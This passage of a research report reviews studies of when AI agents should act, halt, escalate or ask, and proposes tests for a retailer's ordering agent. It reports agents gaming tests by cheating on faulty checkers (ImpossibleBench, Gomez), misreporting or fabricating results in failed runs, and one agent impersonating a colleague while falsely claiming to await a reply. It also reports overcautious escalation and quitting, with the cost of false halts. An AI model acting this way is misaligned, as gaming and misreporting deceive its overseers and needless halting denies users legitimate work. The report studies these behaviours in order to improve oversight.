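In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured estimates and thresholds separately. They took cases from five sets of recorded human decisions: whether guests cancelled hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether reviewers marked Wikipedia comments as toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, and whom a driverless car should save in a crash. They treated the crash dilemmas as a side check because agents rarely face such choices. Each model predicted the human decision, then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

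To isolate the threshold, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then fitted a straight line to the share of cases the model escalated at each level of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line shows the model escalating half of the cases.

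| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half of the cases | Same point as a chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

For the two models in the last row, the fitted line stays above one half even at perfect accuracy. Several models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly, so a single threshold simplifies their behaviour. The instructions gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a retailer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would raise its threshold from 9% to 47% without changing its instructions.

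The researchers then left out the accuracy figure, so the model had to rely on its own sense of how often it was right. If a model escalated 30% of cases, they took the stated accuracy that had earlier led it to escalate 30% as its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a model treats its own confidence the same way it treats a stated figure.

The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. They were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80% against an actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments, so moving a single threshold can't correct both errors.

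Models' confidence in their own accuracy also did little to predict how cautious they were. Mixtral 8x7B rated its own accuracy highest and still escalated most cases. On the crash dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of cases, almost regardless of the accuracy figure.

### Costs, reasoning and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of error is above 25%. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

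| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The cost ratio as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, but no cost ratio | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without the cost ratio are a harsh comparison, since a model can't aim for a threshold it hasn't been given. It is more telling that Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the ratio until it could also reason at length.

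Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read off the accuracy, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in almost every case, including all the film cases, which it had not seen in training.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact number matters, it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule, which a few lines of ordinary software could do, but not to estimate its own chance of error. The ordering agent needs that skill because nobody gives it the probability that a stock count is wrong.

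### Recognising bad data and being ready to halt

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate recognition from readiness when an agent gives no estimates. Let H be the share of bad runs that the agent halts and F the share of sound runs that it halts. Its sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the agent tells bad runs from sound ones more reliably. A separate number, the criterion, measures how readily it halts at all.

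Changing only an agent's threshold for halting (its criterion) can look like progress in a test and still lose money. Suppose a retailer tells its agent to be careful, and the agent halts more readily but gets no better at telling good data from bad (d′ stays at 2). A halt costs $50 and a mistaken order costs $5,000.

| | Before the instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs halted | 50% | 84% |
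| Sound runs halted | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Correct decisions in a test where half the runs are bad | 74% | 84% |
| Cost of 100,000 orders when 1 in 1,000 is bad | $366,000 | $876,000 |

The test score rises by ten points, but the cost more than doubles, to well above the $500,000 the retailer would lose by never halting.

Instructions seem to mainly affect the criterion, which is how readily a model refuses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of standing instruction. After allowing for other factors, the kind of instruction explained 29% of the variation in readiness to refuse but only 8% of the variation in d′, which measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. Every model refused more readily when told to refuse harmful requests than when told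 to answer directly. More explicit instructions made models refuse more without reliably raising d′.

Telling models to answer only when the evidence supported it produced a slightly lower d′ than telling them to answer directly. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counted a clarifying question about an unsafe request as a failure to refuse. The study is indirect evidence about suspect data because it concerns harmful requests, and it tested the three newest models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

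Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested 44 open models on whether a situation calls for any action, which is closer to the question the ordering agent faces. For example, they asked whether using a humidifier was wise in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Within a model family, larger models were generally better at recognising when action was called for. Readiness to act depended more on the particular model than on its size. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned towards acting and the other against it.

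Researchers could change how readily a model acted by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, without significantly changing how well it recognised when to stop. On other tests, making models readier to act raised accuracy for those that had been too reluctant and lowered it for those that had been too eager. Training on correct answers improved recognition, but it also changed how readily the models acted.

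Dong and colleagues also found that models responded to whether an action would help but not to how much it would help. No model approved large improvements reliably more often than small ones. An ordering agent that behaved the same way would treat a doubt about five cans of beans much like a doubt about 40,000 units.

Agents with similar scores can also have opposite faults in full agent runs. In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled almost the same share of task pairs correctly. But Liu and colleagues report that Gemini was right on 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the tasks it should have declined, while Claude was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. An instruction to be more cautious might help Gemini and harm Claude.

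Asking an agent how confident it is may not reveal its threshold for stopping either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports only a weak link between open models' stated confidence and their decisions to abstain, partly because the models nearly always rated their confidence at the top of the scale.

### Asking for information that is missing

Halting is most useful when it leads to a good question. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. One database task required the number of "quick pit stops" but didn't define "quick". Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions.

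The agent has to discover most of the gaps as it works. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the task description for the database queries, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. If a retailer told its agent to raise all its doubts before starting, the agent would miss many of the gaps.

The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. It supplied the answer if a question was aimed at a listed gap and otherwise called the question irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues scored the questions on precision, the share that hit a gap, and on recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about. The combined score, Ask-F1, is:

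Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks fifty questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks just one question, and resolves one of the five gaps with it, has 100% precision but 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

The four main models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the facts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task and found 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between six and seven and found 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

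Newer models did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 completed 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, up from 9% and 34% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 27%, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6, but its Ask-F1 fell from 44% to 42%.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask questions. Each question earned 0.3 points if it identified a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps found. Precision and recall both rose on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. The rise in both precision and recall suggests that the model got better at recognizing gaps, because a model that had only become readier to ask would probably have found more gaps but also asked more irrelevant questions.

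But under those points, even without the bonus, a question will raise an agent's expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap, and the bonus lowers that threshold. Every task also had at least three gaps, so no agent faced a task that needed no questions. An ordering agent trained this way might learn that something is always missing and question the buyer about sound orders.

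### Permission to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents more cautious through instructions alone. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, door locks and medical records. Each request was harmless but left out something important.

One version of the instructions never mentioned quitting, and another told the agent it could quit at any time. The most detailed version required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first learn more through safe steps. Like the warning in ToolMaze, this version gave agents a reason for suspicion and permission to stop.

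On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bare permission raised safety by only 0.17. In one published example, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. The agent with bare permission recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address, while the agent with the detailed instructions stopped and asked.

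Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its helpfulness fell by 0.31. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the detailed instructions, and its safety score fell slightly.

The small loss of helpfulness is poor evidence that false halts do little harm. Every request left something out, and the simulator was designed to create situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm, so quitting was seldom a mistake. Helpfulness averaged only about 1 out of 3 even without quitting, so quitting could not lower it much. An agent that made no risky tool call earned full marks for safety, and the scoring rules for helpfulness gave credit for a clear explanation of why a task could not go ahead.

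The same language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and judged both safety and helpfulness. The judge also received a list of what each request had left out and what could go wrong, so it was likely to rate caution favorably. Because the tools were simulated, waiting for an answer had no real consequences, such as a shop running out of stock.

Almost all orders in the purchasing chain are sound. If the same instructions made the ordering agent halt 5% of sound orders, 100,000 runs would include about 5,000 false halts, costing $250,000. That is five times what the retailer would lose by never halting, at $500 per mistaken order. The experiment had no sound tasks with which to measure the rate of false halts.

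### An approved way out of an impossible task

Some agents know that their input is wrong and work around it because they see no acceptable way to stop. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. For instance, a test might require the program to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions gave the description priority, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

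Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on short tasks than on larger ones. It cheated on 92% of short tasks under loose instructions, but on 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On larger tasks involving real software projects, stricter instructions lowered the rate from 66% to 54%.

The researchers then let the agent submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and immediately ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, sound tasks fell relatively little.

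The strict instructions already told the agent to stop, but without the exit, the software reported failed tests and had the agent try again. A retailer could make the same mistake by telling its ordering agent to halt when counts are doubtful while a scheduler restarts every unfinished run.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the altered tasks, left out 66 of 348 tasks of this larger kind because their changed test files were broken. These faults make the exact cheating rates less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference between runs with and without the exit.

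A newer experiment supports the main result. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on nine solvable programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Agents could report a fault through a tool, read a policy against cheating, or do both.

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating |
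|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and agents solved about as many problems as before at about the same cost. But Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. The text accompanying the tool also told agents that reporting was always better than cheating, so the 15.0% reflects some persuasion as well as access to the tool.

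Many agents had noticed the fault before they had a tool for reporting it. Across all the runs, the agent's visible reasoning or code comments mentioned a problem with the checker in 44%, but the submitted answer mentioned one in only 12%. When agents used the tool, 153 of their 154 reports named the real fault. However, Gomez offered the tool only on problems that had a fault to report, and agents attempted sound problems without it, so nobody knows how often they would have raised a false alarm.

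### Choosing between prompts, exits and training

| Change | Main effect | Evidence about sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions to quit (Bonagiri and colleagues) | Safety up 0.40 on a 0 to 3 scale | None |
| An exit that ends the run (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5's cheating down 45 points | Small loss of performance |
| A reporting tool and a policy (Gomez) | Cheating down 18 points | None with the tool |
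| The cost ratio and more reasoning (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju) | GPT-5-mini's correct choices up 22 points | The score includes cases where acting was right |
| Training on the cost rule (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju) | Almost every choice correct, given the accuracy | The score includes cases where acting was right |
| Training to ask (Trinh and colleagues) | Better precision and recall | None, since every task had gaps |

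The six changes can't be ranked by effect size because their effects are on different scales. For an agent that already sees the problem, an approved exit has the best support. It is easy to add and worked in two separate experiments on programming tasks. ImpasseBench's escalation tool, which caused few needless handovers, also supports it.

Editing the prompt is the quickest change to make and to reverse, but it can make an overcautious agent worse. The retailer should find out whether its agent stops too often or too rarely before telling it to be careful.

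Training is the most promising way to improve the estimate itself, but the retailer would need records of which counts turned out to be wrong. If staff recount the shelves only after a halt, the agent can't learn from the bad counts it accepted.

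## Records of failed runs and automatic checks outside the agent

A planted fault shows how an agent handles a problem chosen by a researcher. To see how runs fail on their own, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from two public collections released in 2025 (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The runs came from six multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on questions that called for web searches or code.

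### Ninety-five failed runs

For each run, the study traced the failure back to the earliest mistake that led to it. It also recorded any message or tool output along the way that contradicted the mistake, whether an agent used that information, and what happened next.

Most mistakes came early, typically in the first fifth of a run, and the wrong result appeared much later. In 42% of the mistakes, the agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. Another 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup that never took place.

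In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence of the mistake appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). No response fully corrected the error, and only four partly corrected it. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way. The ordering agent would do the same if it cancelled a doubtful order and asked the forecasting agent for a new quantity without getting anyone to correct the stock count.

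Like the incident reports, the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside their own test environment, so they also provide little evidence about purchases or payments.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the records, and Wang and colleagues haven't measured how well it agrees with people on them. They did compare the step where Claude said each failure started with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs that had such labels. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the two labels answer slightly different questions.

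A simple text search, which doesn't depend on Claude, showed that the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A retailer's scheduler could similarly send last week's order whenever the ordering agent stops. That fallback is sensible if the retailer has approved it, but otherwise an order still goes out after the agent correctly halted.

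Asking for help can also go wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An agent that escalates needs confirmation that its question reached the right person.

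### Checks and approvals in published automations

Tang and colleagues found some form of error handling in 1,829 of the 6,003 n8n templates, but could link it to a language model's output in only 684, or 11% of all the templates. The rest of the error handling mostly deals with failures elsewhere in the chain, such as a service that doesn't respond.

Some of these settings could hide a fault. One of them, which appears 1,575 times, makes a step pass on a result even when it has no data. If the inventory system returned nothing, a later step might then take the empty result to mean that the warehouse is empty.

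In 4,268 templates, a model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database. Only 167 of these had a detectable step where a person approved the action first. Another 2,509 passed the output through automatic logic, such as a condition or a format check, and the remaining 1,592 had neither. Companies may add approvals before they use a template.

A template for tracking invoices has more safeguards than most templates. Software converts an uploaded invoice to text, and Claude extracts the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. A person decides the unclear cases. But Tang and colleagues point out that such checks don't establish that the extracted content matches the original invoice. If the model read $1,000 as $10,000, the wrong amount could pass them all.

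### How often Claude Code stops to ask

When a chain has few outside checks, more depends on the agent's decision to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks in Anthropic's data, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

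Anthropic also used Claude to sort the stops by reason. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing access (12%) and seeking approval (11%). Doubt about the data is not a separate category, but some of the diagnostic stops may have involved it.

Stopping more often on harder tasks is consistent with an agent recognising its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. In about a third of interruptions, humans supplied missing technical context or corrections, so Claude probably carried on in some cases where a question would have helped. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

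In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the share is similarly low in a purchasing chain, the retailer can check every irreversible action strictly without slowing most of the work.

### Rules for format, range and past values

An outside check applies the same test each time, whatever the agent has concluded. The simplest checks test format and range. For example, a one-line rule can reject a negative stock count.

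Such rules can prevent failures that a language model tends to miss. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which language models plan and write code for processing data. In tests on 105 scientific tasks, 18 failures occurred because the generated code treated placeholders for missing measurements, such as 9999.99, as real measurements. Adding a standard step to remove the placeholders eliminated these failures.

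A check can also compare new data with past data. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) applies this to recurring data jobs. If every past run produced 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with only 10 rows is probably faulty. The method is designed to flag very few sound runs, for example 1 in 10,000. At that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 is bad and the check catches only half of the bad runs, 83% of its flags would still be correct. Only 4.5% of the flags from the retailer's earlier check were correct.

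According to the paper, row counts are a poor signal when they normally vary a lot. The retailer has the same problem with stock levels. A tenfold fall in toothpaste stock is suspicious because toothpaste sells steadily, but umbrellas may sell out in a wet week.

Software can learn more detailed rules from past runs. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) did this with 400 fault-free workflows from ToolMaze. Their program looked for patterns that held in every example. For instance, a weather reply might always name the requested city, a price might always be positive, or a departure date might never come after the return date.

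On difficult tasks, the learned rules flagged 79.6% of implicit faults and 1.39% of sound replies. An earlier check based only on format caught 55% of faults and flagged 18% of sound replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is bad, the chance that a flagged reply contains bad data is 5.4% for the learned rules and 0.3% for the format check. If the threshold for halting is a 1% chance of bad data, the ordering agent should halt on a flag from the learned rules and ignore one from the format check.

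Those rates are for single replies. In a run with ten sound replies, the learned rules would raise at least one false flag about 13% of the time if the errors were independent, which is frequent enough to cause alarm fatigue. The rules also miss faults that don't fit the kinds of pattern the program looks for. In a test with faults modelled on real incidents, detection of such faults fell to 46%.

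This monitor attaches a warning to the suspicious reply and lists other tools the agent could use, but it never blocks an action. The warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, while extra detail about the fault made no measurable difference. The list gave agents something to do about the problem, as did the partly completed ticket that ImpasseBench's monitor offered.

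### Cross-checks between sources

A cross-check compares two records that should agree. Panthi and Abdelfattah used one for a simulated online shop, where the net payment for an order must equal the total price of its items unless the customer has cancelled the order. This rule needs no past data and works as well for unusual orders as for ordinary ones.

Such checks can also run before an action takes effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short pieces of code compare an agent's proposed action with the current database and block any action that breaks a rule. Agents completed more tasks with these checks, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to finish.

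The retailer could block any order that, added to the goods already on their way, would exceed the warehouse's capacity. This would stop an order of 40,000 units for a warehouse that holds 30,000, even if the false count looked plausible, because the rule doesn't use the count. It would miss the same mistake in a larger warehouse.

### Why two monitors had such different results

Two studies tested automatic monitors that checked different information, and their results differed sharply. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, reports good detection with no false alarms, while Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that a monitor missed nearly every planted error.

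One of Dubey's checks compares each tool reply with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step. That result is statistically compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 0.16%. Even at that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 had bad data, a flagged run would have a 22% chance of being bad. That chance would justify a halt even if a mistaken order cost only $500.

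Two further checks apply to the agent's answer. One recalculates the total from the tool replies the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. In a new set of 120 runs, they caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs. When Dubey combined such checks with rollback, which returns a run to an earlier saved state, the success rate over 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. The check on the form of replies did not contribute to that gain.

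Gurram's monitor stops a run after the second error message from a tool, or when the final answer contains a number that no tool returned. Gurram tested it by changing one detail of the agent's first request to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London or a different patient's number. The error-message check fired in 3.2% of the 374 altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks.

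The monitor had nothing to react to, because the weather service answered the request for Manchester correctly and returned no error. The temperature in the agent's answer also matched a tool's reply. In runs where every request went through without errors, the planted error still raised the share of wrong answers from 26% to 71%, and agents rarely repeated the request with the right city.

| Check | What it reads | What it flagged | A fault it would miss |
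|---|---|---|---|
| Form of replies | Whether a reply has a form that the tool can return | 46% of corrupted runs, none of 1,825 healthy runs | A normal reply with a wrong number |
| Totals and required calls | The final total, the replies and the calls made | 93% of failed runs, none of 64 sound runs | A total correctly calculated from wrong figures |
| Tool errors | Error messages | 3.2% of altered runs, 3.5% of the same tasks unaltered | A valid request for the wrong city |

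Dubey's check on form would probably have missed the Manchester error too, since a forecast for the wrong city has the right form. Dubey acknowledges that no monitor can detect a well-formed wrong value without an outside reference. The results therefore don't show that one monitor is better than the other on the same faults.

To catch the Manchester error, a check would have to compare the request the agent sent with the task it received. Gurram suggests this, but only as future work. The retailer could also check that the product code in an order matches the one in the forecasting agent's instruction. This would catch an ordering agent that bought the wrong product. It would not catch a false count, because the order would still match the instruction.

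Gurram's study also shows how a poor monitor can look useful. With one model, the monitor stopped a third of the tasks and cut the share of tasks ending in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping a third of the tasks at random would have lowered it to 37.1%. When Gurram scored the answers more strictly, the monitor did no better than random stopping. In the paper's November 2026 revision, Gurram withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor helped every model that used tools.

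Another type of monitor learns an agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Dubey fitted one to a single model and then moved it to another, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs until it was refitted, after which it worked well. The fixed checks on totals and required calls needed no adjustment for the new model. A retailer that upgrades its ordering agent can therefore probably keep its fixed checks but would have to refit a behaviour monitor.

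### Rolling back after a check fails

Rollback works better when the agent is told which check failed. In Dubey's tests, returning a failed run to the last step where the agent gathered facts and continuing from there recovered 16% of failures. Telling the agent which check had failed raised that to 45%. Giving it the details of the failure, sometimes including the correct total, did no better. The tests used small local models on simple tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to a purchasing chain.

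Dubey's system escalates a reply with an impossible form instead of rolling back, because a broken tool is likely to return the same reply.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

When a plan is faulty, Khurana's system rolls back in two stages. It first restores the data from before the failed step and tries that step differently. After repeated failures, it returns to the planning stage with a record of what went wrong. In one task, the system had to count modern cities close to ancient Roman ones. The first plan treated this as a simple filter, and eleven rewrites of the code failed. A new plan with a separate step for matching locations succeeded.

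Restoring the agent's state doesn't undo what it has already sent. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions that had already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software often prevents this by attaching a unique number to each request so the recipient can ignore a repeat. But a language model may word its second request slightly differently, which would change a number calculated from the wording. The retailer should therefore assign the order number before the agent writes the order, and keep the same number for every retry.

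### When a fixed limit on lost rows misfires

Khurana's system also monitors what share of its data rows each step loses. It warns at a loss of 30% and treats 90% as critical, limits that Khurana tuned on 30 tasks. The 30% limit is a compromise between catching faulty filters and avoiding false alarms over legitimate summaries. The upper limit is 90% because later steps always produced wrong answers at that point.

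In the purchasing chain, both limits can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Suppose the retailer has ten warehouses with equally long stock lists. A step that correctly selects one warehouse removes 90% of the rows and triggers the critical alarm. So does a step that turns 30 days of sales into a monthly total, which removes about 97%. But an update that accidentally skips two warehouses loses only 20% of the rows and triggers no alarm.

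Moving the limit doesn't solve the problem. An update that stops after the first of the ten warehouses also loses 90% of the rows, so the same figure can come from a serious fault or from a step that worked as intended. To distinguish the two, the check must be given the step's purpose.

Khurana's system can partly account for this. Before a step runs, a language model predicts whether the number of rows should stay the same, fall or grow. The retailer could make the prediction more precise. If the task is to select warehouse 4, the result should contain as many rows as the source holds for warehouse 4. Ordinary code enforces the prediction, but the prediction depends on the agent's understanding of the task and will be wrong if the agent has misunderstood it.

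Fixed limits work much better when no legitimate step comes close to them. In one of Khurana's cases, generated code had to combine three files of measurements that lacked column headings. It read the first row of data as headings, and the combined table came out 260 times too large. The code raised no error, but the monitor, which had a limit of fivefold growth, caught the fault while the system was still testing on a sample of 100 rows.

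### Dividing the work between rules and the agent

Fixed rules suit anything that is wrong whatever the task, such as a negative count, a placeholder value, a total that doesn't add up or a second payment for the same order. The retailer should use ordinary code to stop these before the agent acts, since the records and experiments show agents reading such evidence and carrying on.

The agent's understanding matters when the same figure can be right or wrong depending on a step's purpose or recent events. A rule can flag a tenfold fall in stock or a 90% loss of rows, but the agent has to work out whether a product recall or a request for one warehouse's data explains it. The agent also has to interpret a supplier's message that 35,000 units are already on their way.

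Neither approach can detect a plausible but false count if every record the agent can reach was copied from that count, so the retailer still needs to recount some shelves.

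## How to test whether an agent halts when it should

The retailer can find out how often its own ordering agent will halt by running it in a copy of the chain, with a simulated supplier and bank, and corrupting some of the data. It can't get this rate from published experiments, because the rate depends on the agent's model, its instructions, the records it can reach and the faults it meets.

Software companies have long tested ordinary systems in a similar way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice, called chaos engineering, to Netflix's Simian Army, which deliberately caused failures in live systems to test whether the systems could handle them.

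### Matched runs that differ in one fact

The retailer can start with past orders for which someone has checked the real stock, and make several versions of each.

| Version | What the records show | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | The count is steady | Place the order |
| Real fall | The count fell tenfold, and the delivery log shows the goods leaving in a recall | Place the order |
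| False fall | The count fell tenfold, and the delivery log shows nothing leaving | Hold the order and ask the buyer |
| Temporary error | The count came from an unfinished update, and a new reading is normal | Read again and get a corrected order |
| Trivial error | The count is five units too low | Place the order |

The real fall and the false fall differ only in the delivery log. An agent that halts over any strange number gets one right and the other wrong, so the retailer should score them as a pair, as Liu and colleagues did in AgentAbstain. An agent that acts at random can't get more than 25% of such pairs right. Liu and colleagues also replayed the sound version of each task to confirm that an agent could complete it. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

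The temporary error is meant to catch agents that give up too soon. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents file an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects. An agent that tried to finish with work missing could receive either a neutral offer of another turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 65.7% with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral version succeeded, GitLab's tools had rejected requests for one or five seconds. The advised agents did not try again and reported the task as incomplete. The advice told them to report blocked steps as incomplete, although Gupta could not establish that this instruction caused the failures.

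The retailer should also make the false fall harder to detect in some tests than in others. In the easiest version, the order arrives with both stock counts and the delivery figures. In a harder one, the agent has to look up the delivery log itself. In the hardest, the log is a copy of the false count, so all the records match. The retailer should report those runs separately as a limit of its records. It can also vary the size of the fall, from twofold to tenfold, to see where the agent starts to halt.

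Testers should run each version twice, once with a supplier who accepts cancellations and once with a supplier who refuses them, to see whether the agent halts more readily when a mistake would cost more.

The retailer needs many different orders, because copies of one order are not independent evidence. It also needs far more sound runs than an ordinary test would include. If an agent wrongly halts 1 of 100 sound runs, its true false-halt rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5.4%. If it wrongly halts 10 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

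### Marking when the agent knew enough

In each run, the retailer can mark the point of sufficient evidence, written t*, as Chen and colleagues did in ImpasseBench. For the false fall, the agent reaches t* once it has seen both the drop in stock and the delivery log with no matching shipment. The test also needs a generous step limit. ImpasseBench's limit of 80 steps allowed 98.5% of runs with no fault or a recoverable fault to finish.

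An agent that never opens the delivery log never reaches t*. Instructing it to halt more readily would not fix this, because its failure is in not investigating.

The retailer also has to confirm that the planted fault reached the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, timeouts took effect in 99% of the trials meant to include them, but missing tools took effect in only 71%, because some agents never called the missing tool. Counting those runs as correct continuations would make the agent look better than it is.

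### What to measure

The two basic measures are:

False-halt rate (F) = false halts / runs in which the order should go out.

Missed-halt rate (M) = missed halts / runs in which the agent should withhold the order.

For delay, the retailer can count the tool calls an agent makes after t*. Chen and colleagues also divide this count by the number of steps left:

Share of remaining steps used = calls after t* / (step limit − t*).

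An agent that knew enough at step 8 and made 36 more calls, with a limit of 80, used half of its remaining steps.

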